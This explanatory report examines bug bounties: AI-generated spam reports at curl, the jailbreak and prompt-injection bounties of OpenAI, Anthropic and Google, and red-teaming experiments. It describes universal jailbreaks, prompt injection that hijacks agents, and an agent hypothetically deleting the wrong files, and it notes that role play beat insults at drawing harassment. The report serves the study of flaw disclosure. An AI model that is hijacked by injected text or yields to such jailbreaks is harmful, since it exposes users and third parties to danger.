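Suppose a person asks a chatbot to find a flaw and sends off whatever it writes. The reward is $500, the chance that the project accepts the report is 2%, and producing it costs $5 in time and computing. On average the sender gains

$$0.02 \times 500 - 5 = 5$$

dollars per report, so it pays to send as many as possible, although 98% of them waste the maintainers' time.

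Now suppose the project asks for a deposit, which it returns if it accepts the report and keeps if it doesn't. With a reward $R$, a chance of acceptance $p$, a cost $c$ and a deposit $D$, the average gain is

$$pR - c - (1-p)D.$$

Setting this to zero gives the deposit at which the sender breaks even:

$$D = \frac{pR - c}{1-p} = \frac{5}{0.98} \approx 5.10.$$

Any deposit above about $5.10 makes the careless report lose money on average. A careful researcher who spends $100 worth of time on a report with a 60% chance of acceptance gains $200 on average without a deposit, and a $6 deposit reduces that by only $2.40.

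Larger rewards need much larger deposits. If the same careless sender had a 2% chance of winning $10,000, the break-even deposit would be about $199. A student who had found a real flaw might not be able to afford that.

By the same calculation, bad reports can continue after a bounty ends. Without a reward, the careless sender loses $5 on each report, unless they value public credit for finding a flaw. At a 2% chance of success, the credit would have to be worth more than $250 to them. If a better tool raises the chance to 15%, credit worth $34 is enough. If AI instead cuts the cost of a report to 10 cents, credit worth just over $5 is enough even at a 2% chance. Cheaper and better tools can therefore increase the number of reports even as the rewards disappear, which is what happened at curl.

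A deposit deters only people who know that their odds are poor. Stenberg thinks many senders honestly believe that the chatbot has found a flaw. Someone who puts the chance of winning the $500 bounty at 50% would risk a $6 deposit, because they would expect to gain over $240. Losing a few deposits might teach them that their odds are worse, but the maintainers would have to read those reports first.

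### Deposits, reputations and bans

In May 2025, Stenberg wrote in frustration that curl would charge people for wasting its time if it could. He considered the idea more fully that summer and rejected it. He thought a fee was hostile for a project that tries to be open to everyone, neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for collecting one, and he didn't want to manage the money. In his February talk, he said more broadly that every way of limiting bad reports also makes it harder to send good ones.

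A deposit would especially penalize people who make honest mistakes. At curl, 43% of reports in 2026 described real bugs that the maintainers didn't consider vulnerabilities, and the line between the two is often a matter of judgement. If those reporters lost their deposits, some would stop reporting anything they weren't sure about. The project could refund everyone who reported in good faith, but the maintainers would have to judge people's intentions as well as their reports. The day-care fines also suggest that people who pay to send a report may feel entitled to send a poor one.

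Some bounties charge for reports anyway. Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, requires people to destroy a sum of its currency before they can submit a report. It gives no refunds, so even a researcher who finds a real flaw pays the fee, although a large enough reward makes up for it. Because the money is destroyed, Ethereum gains nothing by rejecting a report. A dishonest company that kept deposits could profit by rejecting valid reports, a risk raised in *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*. One reader of that post suggested giving forfeited deposits to charity, which would solve the same problem.

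Reputation requirements work like a deposit, except that researchers risk their record instead of money. HackerOne gives each researcher a score called Signal, which rises when organisations accept their reports and falls when organisations mark them as spam or not applicable. Node.js requires a score of at least 1.0. According to HackerOne's *Signal Requirements*, researchers below a programme's threshold get a small number of trial reports, which they must share among all the programmes that would otherwise exclude them. The score covers only the past 365 days, so early mistakes eventually stop counting.

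The drawback is that newcomers have no record to risk. Google's study found that a small group of newcomers supplied much of the increase in bugs reported after Google raised its rewards, and a strict requirement might have kept some of them out. Node.js lets people without the required score contact its security team through the messaging service Slack. That helps someone who has found one serious flaw and is willing to make the extra effort, but probably not someone who would have reported a minor one in passing.

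Bans and reputations both depend on people being unable to start again under a new name. HackerOne dealt with this between July and September 2026 by requiring people to verify their identity before reporting to any programme that pays. Programmes without rewards remain open to all, so the new checks can't explain why curl's reports improved in the spring. Identity checks also create a record of who reporters are, which is a risk for those who fear retaliation. A contractor who wanted to report a danger in an AI model without their employer finding out might reasonably stay away.

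Another approach is to spend less time on bad reports. HackerOne now uses AI agents to close obvious spam, duplicates and irrelevant reports. Lee says the agents handle close to half of all submissions and are at least as accurate as human analysts on these simpler cases. If a researcher objects, a person reviews the decision. This saves maintainers time without requiring anything extra from honest reporters, but it doesn't help with the growing number of valid reports.

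Curl needs more people to fix reported flaws. Stenberg has asked companies that use curl to buy support contracts so that the project can employ more developers. During the July pause, such a contract was the only way to get a vulnerability dealt with before August, but no new customers signed up.

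## What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google pay for, and what they leave out

The maintainers of curl can usually confirm a reported flaw by reading the code, but a company that pays for reports of flaws in an AI model first has to decide what counts as a flaw. A chatbot breaks a rule if it swears at a user or helps one plan a biological attack, but few people would pay the same for both reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have set different limits on what they pay for, and each excludes a good deal.

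Paid safety reporting is recent. When OpenAI launched its first bug bounty in 2023, it asked researchers to report model safety problems through a separate form because investigating them took so much specialist work, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. Anthropic was already paying an invited group to report safety flaws before August 2024, so Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) was not quite right to say that month that no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found such flaws in a chatbot's answers.

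### The main programmes

OpenAI's Bio Bounty pays for universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many requests. OpenAI (2025) first offered it in July 2025 and repeated it for later models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, offered $25,000 to the first entrant to find a single prompt that made the model answer all five of OpenAI's test questions about biological dangers, in a fresh conversation and without setting off its moderation system. On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) turned these contests into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. Applicants state their affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA).

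In March, OpenAI (2026) had also opened a Safety Bug Bounty to the public. It mainly covers agents, AI systems that act on a user's behalf, for instance by browsing the web or sending email. A report can qualify if it shows that an outsider's text can hijack someone's agent (prompt injection) or that an agent does something else likely to cause material harm. OpenAI also pays for reports of leaked company secrets and of ways around its account restrictions. Jailbreaks don't qualify. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the largest reward is $7,500, for reporting a severe, consistently reproducible flaw and suggesting a fix.

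Anthropic's model bounty is for universal jailbreaks too. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in 2024 (*Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*) and raised the maximum to $25,000 in 2025 (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). It admits experienced red teamers by invitation or application, and says that keeping the group closed lets it give them timely feedback. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum by early June 2026, puts the maximum at $35,000 and adds that participants sign an NDA. Anthropic's 2024 and 2025 announcements don't mention a $35,000 maximum or an NDA.

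Google opened an AI bug bounty to the public in October 2025. Its main reward is $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses, for showing that an attacker can make one of Google's flagship AI products take harmful actions. Ways to extract sensitive data earn up to $15,000, and lesser problems, such as help with phishing, up to $5,000, according to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*. Google excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and "alignment issues", as SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported. However, a harmful action that results from injected text can still qualify.

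| Programme | Who may take part | What earns the top reward | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Approved applicants and invited experts | A universal jailbreak on biological dangers | $50,000 |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | The public | A severe, reproducible way to cause harm, with a suggested fix | $7,500 |
| Anthropic model safety bounty | Approved applicants and invited experts | A universal jailbreak on weapons of mass destruction | $25,000 in 2025 |
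| Google AI bounty | The public | Making a flagship product take harmful actions | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |

These companies do more than most AI developers. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared seven of them and listed only Anthropic as paying for universal jailbreaks, although OpenAI started doing so that month. DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI had no such bounty, and Meta paid only for privacy and security problems.

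Ordinary security flaws can earn much more than safety flaws. In November 2026 OpenAI raised the rewards in its separate security bounty to as much as $100,000 for an exceptional finding, or $172,000 with bonuses, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. The larger figure is about 23 times the $7,500 maximum for OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty. If reporters take a large reward as a sign of what a company fears most, as Bénabou and Tirole's 2003 model suggests they might, the gap would encourage them to look for security flaws before safety flaws.

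### Why most jailbreaks earn nothing

The companies' reasons for the narrow scope are mostly practical. An ordinary security flaw is a mistake in particular lines of code, which an engineer can correct. A jailbreak exploits what a model has learned from huge amounts of text, and retraining the model to resist one phrasing may leave many others working. OpenAI excludes disallowed content from its public safety bounty because such cases are "not addressable through traditional security fixes". Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* draws a similar distinction between a loophole that needs a fix and a risk that comes with a useful feature.

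*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) covers the reporting policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these companies, 96 (36%) had no public way to report a flaw, about 40% ran a bounty, and 16% took reports without paying. Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws. The table shows how often the policies explicitly accepted or excluded some of the main types of AI flaw.

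| Type of flaw | Policies accepting it | Policies excluding it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying the model itself | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations (confident false answers) | 1 | 6 |

The counts are small because most policies don't address these flaws individually, but companies were most willing to accept reports of flaws that expose customers' data or the company's own property, and least willing to accept reports of flaws in what the model tells people. Piao and colleagues also looked at 1,130 incidents in a public database of AI failures and found that most involved harmful content.

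The most common reasons companies gave for excluding a flaw were that it had no demonstrable impact (eight cases) and that the model was behaving as expected (seven). Google explained that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". This is a poor reason to exclude jailbreaks that help a user with a weapon, because they put other people at risk. It does justify not paying someone who gets a chatbot to be rude to them.

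People can still report flaws that a bounty excludes. Google encourages researchers to report jailbreaks by other means. Anthropic's May 2026 rules for its public security bounty exclude jailbreaks and harmful content but give an email address for reporting them. However, these channels depend on people writing careful reports without pay while the same company pays others for different reports. Lancker's donation game suggests that this contrast may make people less willing to write unpaid reports. No company has published how many reports it receives at its addresses for unpaid reports.

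People who find jailbreaks can also take them elsewhere. Gray Swan, an AI security company, relaunched a public contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes for breaking leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

### All-or-nothing prizes

The Bio Bounty promises money only for a prompt that gets answers to all five questions. Someone whose prompt gets answers to four has found a serious weakness, but OpenAI decides whether to pay for it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) also offered a second prize of $10,000 to the first team to get answers to all ten of its questions with several different prompts. OpenAI left this prize out of the 2026 terms.

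An invented example shows how much a guaranteed second prize can matter. A biologist is considering spending 60 hours on the bounty and values her time at $50 an hour, or $3,000 in total. She estimates a 2% chance of finding a universal jailbreak and a 30% chance of getting a useful partial result.

| Prizes on offer | Expected earnings |
|---|---|
| $25,000 for full success | $500 |
| $50,000 for full success | $1,000 |
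| $50,000 for full success, $10,000 for a partial result | $4,000 |

Doubling the main prize raises her expected payout by only $500, which still leaves it far below what her time is worth. Guaranteeing $10,000 for a partial result adds $3,000 and makes the attempt worthwhile. To make it worthwhile through the main prize alone, OpenAI would have to offer $150,000. OpenAI might pay her something for a partial result anyway, but she can't plan around an amount it will choose later.

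An all-or-nothing prize also gives her a reason to withhold what she has found. If she reports a prompt that works on four questions, OpenAI may fix the weakness it exploits and end her chance at the $50,000. If she keeps quiet while she tries for the fifth answer, she loses only the chance of a smaller award. The 2026 contest added the risk that somebody else would finish first, which encouraged speed but left a second, different universal jailbreak with no guaranteed reward. Nobody has studied whether participants withhold partial findings, but if they do, OpenAI knows least about its model where the model is close to failing.

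The companies have a reasonable case for concentrating on universal jailbreaks. Anyone trying to build a weapon needs answers to many questions, so a trick that works on all of them is much more dangerous than one that works on a single question. Narrow jailbreaks are also plentiful. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that the AI security firm 0DIN had 130 jailbreaks that worked on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Paying $1,000 for each would have cost $130,000, and many might have been variations on the same idea.

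All-or-nothing prizes can also buy a lot of effort for little money. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a test in which 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype of its safeguards. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, defined as one that worked on all ten forbidden questions. Even if one person had won the full $15,000, Anthropic would have paid less than $5 per hour of work. People who accept such odds must want something besides the money, such as the challenge, early access to a system or a line on a CV. A company that relies on those motives has more to lose by being stingy about partial findings than the size of its prize suggests.

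Anthropic has paid for near misses. In a later public challenge with eight levels, four teams shared $55,000, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. One team passed every level with a universal jailbreak, and another with one that was borderline universal. The other two used several separate jailbreaks, for which payment would have been at OpenAI's discretion under its 2026 terms. The challenge drew 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions.

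### Failures that happen only sometimes

An AI model can respond differently to the same input, so a reporter may see a dangerous failure once and be unable to repeat it. For reports of prompt injection and stolen data, OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty requires the attack to work at least 50% of the time. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* says this rule covers all submissions, but OpenAI's announcement applies it only to that category. For other flaws, the paper quotes a vaguer requirement that they be "consistently reproducible". OpenAI makes an exception for less reliable attacks with a high impact if the researcher can show that they are not a fluke.

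The 50% rule leaves out attacks that would still be useful to a criminal. Suppose an attack works one time in ten and the attacker can try it on 20 people. The chance that it works at least once is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88.$$

An accidental failure can matter at much lower rates. An agent that carries out ten million tasks a day and deletes the wrong files once in every 100,000 tasks will do so 100 times a day, but no single user could reproduce the failure on demand.

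The rule does make triage much easier. If an attack works half the time, an engineer has a 97% chance of seeing it succeed within five attempts. If it works 1% of the time, the engineer needs 299 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed. After the flood of false reports at curl, a company has good reason to want claims it can check in five minutes.

But a fixed cut-off is a crude way to save that time. A researcher with an attack that works 30% of the time has a reason to spend another two weeks improving it before telling OpenAI, while users remain exposed. If the results of the threshold experiment by Berger and colleagues apply here, people may also be less willing to report a flaw that falls short of the cut-off than they would be with no bounty at all. OpenAI could instead ask for the number of attempts and successes, and pay according to both the frequency and the harm of the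 failure. Three failures in 1,000 recorded attempts are good evidence of a rare flaw, even though that rate is far below 50%.

### Six rewards averaging $250

According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty had rewarded only six reports, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the smallest amount it pays. The critique dates the programme to July 2025, which would make the six rewards look like almost a year's total.

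OpenAI announced the public programme on 25 March 2026, so the public had had at most about ten weeks to respond. A few days after the launch, Bugcrowd, which hosts the programme, listed two rewards averaging $500, according to Quinn in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*.

The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile if OpenAI made all six payments after the public launch. The critique's three-month window would then have covered all of them, including the two that averaged $500. With $250 as the minimum, the six would have come to at least

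$$2 \times 500 + 4 \times 250 = 2{,}000$$

dollars, or an average of at least $333. One possible explanation is that the programme ran privately before March and that the first two rewards date from then. That would also explain the July 2025 date. But OpenAI's first bio bounty opened in July 2025 as well, so the critique may simply have confused the two.

On either reading, OpenAI had probably paid only a few thousand dollars for public safety reports by early June. Its older security bounty had rewarded 417 reports by late March, with a recent average payment of $590.95. The totals aren't comparable because the security bounty had been running for nearly three years. The averages are somewhat more comparable, and safety reporters appear to have earned less than half as much per accepted report as security reporters.

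The reason for the low numbers is less clear. According to the critique, the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's products were already fairly robust, but it is also possible that few people knew about the bounty or that OpenAI was rejecting reports to save money. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without knowing how many reports were submitted. Six accepted reports out of ten would suggest that hardly anyone was looking, while six out of 2,000 would suggest either many bad reports, as at curl, or a very strict reading of the rules. The critique recommends that companies publish examples of accepted and rejected reports, with reasons, to help researchers judge whether an attempt is worth their time.

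It also gives outdated details for the Bio Bounty, listing a reward of $25,000 and a duration of about three months. OpenAI made the programme permanent in July and doubled the reward. The increase does not affect the public bounty, where most people without credentials have to send their reports.

### What confidentiality buys

In the 2025 and 2026 bio contests, OpenAI's NDA covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Participants therefore could not publish a method that broke the model's safeguards, or their correspondence with OpenAI about a disputed award. They would also need permission to say that they had tried for a month and failed, although that would be useful evidence that the safeguards worked. The published summary lists no exceptions, but the agreement itself may contain some.

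The public programmes are less strict. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty follows the rules of its security bounty, with some additions. When OpenAI launched the security bounty in 2023, it asked researchers to keep details confidential until it authorised their release, typically within 90 days, according to Programmer DD in *OpenAI Launches $20K Bug Bounty*. In its public rules, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for written confirmation, for which the rules themselves set no deadline. Anthropic also promises never to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other companies. That promise helps reports reach other affected companies, but it is part of the security bounty, which does not cover jailbreaks.

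For biological dangers, the case for secrecy is strong. Publishing a jailbreak reveals the weakness to the developer and would-be attackers on the same day, and the developer may need weeks to fix it. In June 2026 Anthropic said it suspected that no company could yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. If so, some published methods would keep working for as long as the model was in use.

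Companies also have a commercial reason to keep findings private, because a reported flaw can force them to withdraw a product. Researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, and the US government learned of their report. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government imposed export controls on 12 June, three days after the model's release. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic found in tests that several weaker models could identify the same software vulnerabilities as Fable 5. It regarded the jailbreak as minor but still trained a new safeguard, which blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases.

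This episode seems to be both a warning about reports that spread before anyone has agreed how serious they are and evidence that spreading a report widely gets results, since Anthropic built a fix within weeks. But a company that has lost access to its best models for more than two weeks has good reason to want the next report sent to it alone.

Anthropic responded by opening a channel on HackerOne for reports of jailbreaks that unlock Fable 5's hacking abilities. It didn't mention payment in its announcements. Anthropic also published a draft scale for rating such jailbreaks, and one of its four factors is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero on that factor. This is sensible for measuring danger, but it would be a bad basis for rewards, because a reporter who kept the technique confidential could earn less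 than one who posted it online. Anthropic has not proposed using the scale to set rewards.

Secrecy also leaves other developers exposed to the same jailbreaks, which can keep working on later models. Hall reports that 11 jailbreaks already known to 0DIN worked on Fable 5 the day it came out. If a Bio Bounty participant found a prompt that also defeated a rival's safeguards, the NDA could keep the rival from learning of it unless OpenAI passed on the warning.

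No published data show whether these bounties have reduced unpaid or public disclosure. People still publish jailbreaks. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) pointed to one public claim soon after the model's release. But we can't tell from this how many other jailbreaks a paying company has kept private, or how many of those would have been published if the finders hadn't been paid.

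Counting public jailbreaks before and after a bounty opens wouldn't settle the question either, because models are becoming harder to break. Of 0DIN's known jailbreaks, 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, though the suspension cut testing on Fable 5 short. Public reports could therefore fall because safeguards improved, even if researchers were just as willing to publish. A convincing study would follow the same researchers over time and compare those admitted to a company's private bounty with similar applicants it rejected. OpenAI and Anthropic both choose among applicants, so they already have the lists needed to start such a study.

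### Uber's $100,000 payment

The clearest abuse of a bug bounty happened outside AI, at Uber. In November 2016 two hackers told the company that they had downloaded records on 57 million passengers and drivers, including about 600,000 driver's licence numbers, and demanded money. Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, arranged to pay them $100,000 in bitcoin through the company's bug bounty, which normally paid no more than $10,000. The hackers signed NDAs falsely stating that they had not taken or stored any data.

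Uber had a reason to keep the breach quiet, because the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating an earlier one. Sullivan had testified to the agency about Uber's security only days before the hackers got in touch. Uber told neither the agency nor the people whose data the hackers had taken. New management disclosed the breach in November 2017 and fired Sullivan. In 2022 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of obstructing the agency's investigation and of concealing a felony. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the convictions in March 2025. The hackers pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit extortion.

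The payment to the hackers made their crime look like routine research, and the NDA kept the news from people who could have protected themselves. The money didn't corrupt honest reporters, because the hackers had demanded a ransom from the start. OpenAI's exit agreements similarly limited what former staff could make public.

An AI company could misuse a safety bounty in the same way, for instance by classifying a leak of dangerous information as a bounty finding and relying on the NDA to keep it from a regulator. Nothing suggests that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has done so. Anthropic's public rules forbid researchers from demanding payment as a condition of disclosure, which would rule out a deal like Uber's if the company followed them. But rules for researchers aren't enough, because in Uber's case the company wanted the secrecy. It would help if every NDA included a clause allowing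 participants to talk to regulators and confirming that payment doesn't affect the company's own duty to report.

### A shared system for reporting flaws

According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), Shayne Longpre, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has complained that developers may never act on a flaw reported by private email, that a public post amounts to shaming, and that neither ensures a fix. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarises a middle course that Longpre and 33 co-authors proposed in 2025.

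Under their proposal, a researcher would use a standard form to identify the system, describe the flaw, explain how to reproduce it and name the policy it violates. For a flaw in a model's outputs, the researcher would also include statistics on how often the bad output appears. Companies could then judge rare failures without a 50% cut-off. Developers would accept anonymous reports and widen their bounties beyond security to cover safety and trustworthiness.

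Developers would also promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules, which is known as a safe harbour. Many companies' terms of service forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, which good testing may require, and a company can suspend a well-meaning researcher's account. Piao and colleagues found safe harbours in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that did not. A safe harbour costs a company much less than a bounty, and it may bring in reports from people whom money would not attract, such as academics who want to publish.

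The most ambitious part of the proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center. It would receive reports, pass them to every company whose systems might share the flaw and to government agencies where appropriate, and release them to the public after a delay. For sensitive flaws, it would set the length of the delay and consider requests for more time. Developers would still have time to fix a dangerous jailbreak, but they could no longer decide alone whether their competitors or the public heard about it.

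Some hard problems with the proposal remain unsolved. A central store of unfixed jailbreaks would be an attractive target for thieves, and some biological findings may be too dangerous to publish after any delay. Companies would also have to cooperate, including by changing their NDAs. Under the terms of OpenAI's 2026 contest, a participant who found a universal jailbreak would have needed OpenAI's permission to send it to such a centre.

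## Two tests of paying people to find a model's flaws

AI companies publish the rules of their bounties but few of the results, so it is hard to tell how a payment rule changes what people report. Two tests outside those companies offer more detail. In one, economists paid online workers based on how software scored each of a chatbot's replies. In the other, hackers at a conference earned money if they persuaded a panel that a model's documentation needed changing.

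### Paying for novelty

People who attack the same model tend to try the same things, so a company can pay twenty red teamers and get twenty reports of the same weakness. Dominik Rehse, Sebastian Valet and Johannes Walter, economists at the ZEW research institute in Mannheim, tested whether a bonus for novelty would lead people to try different attacks. Walter's doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems* (2026), gives the finished account.

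The researchers recruited 521 Americans in April 2025 and another 554 in July through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant held three chats with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model with weak safeguards, and tried to make it produce harassing text. OpenAI's moderation software scored every reply from 0 (not harassing) to 1 (very harassing). A second program scored novelty, also from 0 to 1, by measuring how much a reply differed in meaning from the most similar reply that anyone in the same group had already obtained in another chat.

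Participants earned a fixed fee plus a bonus for their best reply in each chat. A randomly chosen control group saw only the harassment score, and their bonus depended on nothing else. The novelty group saw both scores and earned a bonus based on the two multiplied together. If $B$ is the control group's maximum bonus, $h$ the harassment score and $n$ the novelty factor, the bonuses were

$$\text{control: } B h \qquad\qquad \text{novelty group: } B h n.$$

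The novelty factor ranged from 0 to 1 in April and from 1 to 2 in July. In both months, a control participant earned 0.6 of the maximum for a reply with a harassment score of 0.6. If the same reply had a novelty score halfway along the scale, a participant in the novelty group earned $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$ of the maximum in April and $0.6 \times 1.5 = 0.9$ in July.

The researchers changed the factor to address the objection that the novelty group might do worse only because it was paid less. For an equally harassing reply, the novelty group could earn no more than the control group in April and no less in July. If the novelty group did worse in both months, low pay could not be the whole reason.

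It did worse in both. The table shows average scores for each participant's best replies, with novelty on the 0-to-1 scale throughout. The combined score, which the researchers had chosen in advance as their main measure, is harassment multiplied by novelty.

| | April, control | April, novelty pay | July, control | July, novelty pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score | 0.092 | 0.072 | 0.097 | 0.079 |
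| Harassment | 0.222 | 0.160 | 0.241 | 0.187 |
| Novelty | 0.370 | 0.374 | 0.354 | 0.358 |

Paying for novelty made the replies almost no more novel, and it lowered harassment scores by more than a fifth. For the combined score, the p-values were 0.025 in April and 0.037 in July, but these come from one-sided tests of whether the control group did better. The researchers had predicted the opposite, so a two-sided test is fairer, and it gives borderline p-values of 0.050 and 0.074. The evidence for the fall in harassment is stronger, with two-sided p-values of 0.005 and 0.016.

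The July result is more surprising than the April one. In April, raising a reply's harassment score by 0.1 was worth 0.1 of the maximum bonus to a control participant, but only about 0.037 to someone in the novelty group with a typical novelty score. The novelty group had less reason to push the model hard, and it sent fewer messages (8.5 per chat, against 9.3 in the control group). In July, the same increase was worth more to the novelty group than to the control group, but the novelty group still sent no more messages and got milder replies.

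Walter attributes the gap to people struggling to pursue two goals at once. As evidence, he finds that members of the novelty group usually got lower harassment scores than control participants who used the same approach, so a worse choice of approach doesn't explain the gap. But the novelty group also read longer instructions and saw a second number on the screen, so the experiments can't separate the effect of being paid for novelty from the effect of being told about it. Wording alone can matter a good deal. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) had an AI attacker follow 45 versions of red-teaming instructions. Adding examples was associated with more successful attacks, and adding definitions of harm with fewer. People may respond differently from an AI attacker.

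### When novelty pay looked better

The novelty bonus made people's messages slightly more varied than the control group's, by less than half a percent on the researchers' measure of spread. But the novelty scores of the best replies hardly differed between the groups.

Among replies scoring at least 0.5 for harassment, the novelty group's were more novel in both months (0.425 against 0.406 in April, and 0.419 against 0.403 in July). Their combined score was also higher in April, and about equal in July. Walter concludes that novelty pay mainly produced more replies that were hardly harassing, and recommends rewarding novelty only above a minimum level of harm.

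Setting a minimum is a sensible idea, but the comparison behind it is weaker than it looks, because the bonus affected which replies met the minimum. Suppose an expert and a beginner in the control group get replies with combined scores of 0.4 and 0.2, both harassing enough to count. Their average is 0.3. In the novelty group, an equally good expert also scores 0.4, but the extra goal distracts the beginner, whose reply falls below the minimum and is excluded. The group's average is now 0.4, although nobody did better. Testing whether a minimum helps would require paying people under that rule, which the researchers did not do.

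A minimum would also be a threshold, and thresholds carry the risk that people won't report near misses. That risk matters less here than in a bounty because the software recorded every reply, whether or not it earned anything, so participants could only decide where to look.

*Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming*, an unfinished draft by Rehse, Valet and Walter (2025), was more favorable to novelty pay. It counted the April result as a gain in efficiency because the novelty group produced more combined score per pound of bonus. The dissertation drops that interpretation. The April rule simply paid the novelty group less for the same reply, and in July, when the rule paid them more, the control group produced more combined score per pound.

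Skill mattered more than either payment rule. In both groups, the higher-earning half of participants produced nearly all of the combined score. The most common approaches, which included hate speech and insults, were not very effective. Participants apparently thought that abusing the model would make it abusive. Indirect approaches such as role play were rarer but did much better. A company with a fixed budget might gain more from choosing and training its red teamers than from adjusting their bonuses. But the participants were online workers averaging between £6 and £10 an hour, and experienced red teamers might cope better with two goals.

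### What the score misses

Paying people by a score works only as well as the score itself. The novelty score compared the meaning of replies, so an insult about politics and an insult about sport counted as different even if the same trick produced both, while two different tricks that led to the same insult counted as duplicates. Novelty scores were much the same whichever approach people used, which suggests that the score missed differences in approach. A developer would usually want the score to distinguish tricks rather than insults, because it has to fix the weakness that a trick exploits.

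The score also covered only harassment, so a participant who noticed the model giving dangerous medical advice had no reason to pursue it and nowhere to report it. The researchers chose a single kind of harm to keep the experiment clean, but a company that pays by automatic score can likewise pay only for failures that somebody has already thought of and taught a program to recognise.

Some contests supplement automatic scoring with human judges or extra prizes. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a competition in which entrants tried to slip hidden instructions past AI agents. Software checked whether each attack had worked, and human judges ruled on appeals. The top seven entrants shared $14,600, and the shortest successful prompt on each challenge won $200. Entrants could take the $200 from a rival by finding a shorter prompt, which gave them a reason to keep working on a challenge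 after someone had solved it. But a shorter attack is not necessarily more dangerous.

*IH-Challenge* (2026), a paper on training models to put trusted instructions ahead of untrusted ones, gives some idea of how paid attackers respond to a harder target. It used 127 remote workers and usually offered a $510 bounty for each pairing of a system with a type of task. Workers averaged 33 attempts per task against an ordinary model and 52 against one with the extra training, while their success rate fell from 36% to 12%. The paper interprets the extra attempts as greater effort. If workers stopped once an attack succeeded, the lower success rate could also explain some of the increase. Either way, they did not give up quickly when the bounty became harder to win, at least over a few dozen attempts.

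### Paying for a change to the documentation

In August 2024, at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas, a group called AI Village ran an event that paid participants for arguments instead of scores. Participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an openly published language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and WildGuard, a filter meant to stop it from answering harmful requests. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) says that 495 people took part over two days and sent in 200 reports. The organisers paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

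Entrants had to show that OLMo behaved in a way that its documentation, known as a model card, did not lead users to expect. Before the event, AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants* summarized the rule as payment for any report that led to a change in the documentation.

This is a harder test than it sounds, because a single bad answer proves very little. According to the model card, OLMo would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about minority groups. Someone who asks 20 such questions should therefore expect to get at least one answer fairly often, even if the card is right:

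$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

If the true refusal rate were 95%, the model would answer as many as six of 20 questions only about once in 3,000 tries. But this calculation assumes that the questions are a fair sample, and a hacker could ask 200 and report only the 20 that suited their argument. The event's software made this difficult by recording every prompt and reply, so the judges could see what an entrant had left out. In a few cases, they checked the data and found that it didn't support the report.

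The judges came mainly from the Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes, which together ran OLMo's safety programme. They graded each report on whether the flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the documentation. Entrants could appeal to the event's organisers. The judges checked reports in stages and examined the details only if a report passed the easier tests. Even so, McGregor and colleagues compare each decision to a small peer review. AI Village's grading guide let overloaded judges reply with only a string of abbreviated grades.

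### The rules change overnight

Most of the early reports failed. Hackers are used to proving that a break-in is possible, which takes only one success, so they submitted single prompts that got a harmful answer. The panel sent these reports back because everyone already knew that OLMo could sometimes fail.

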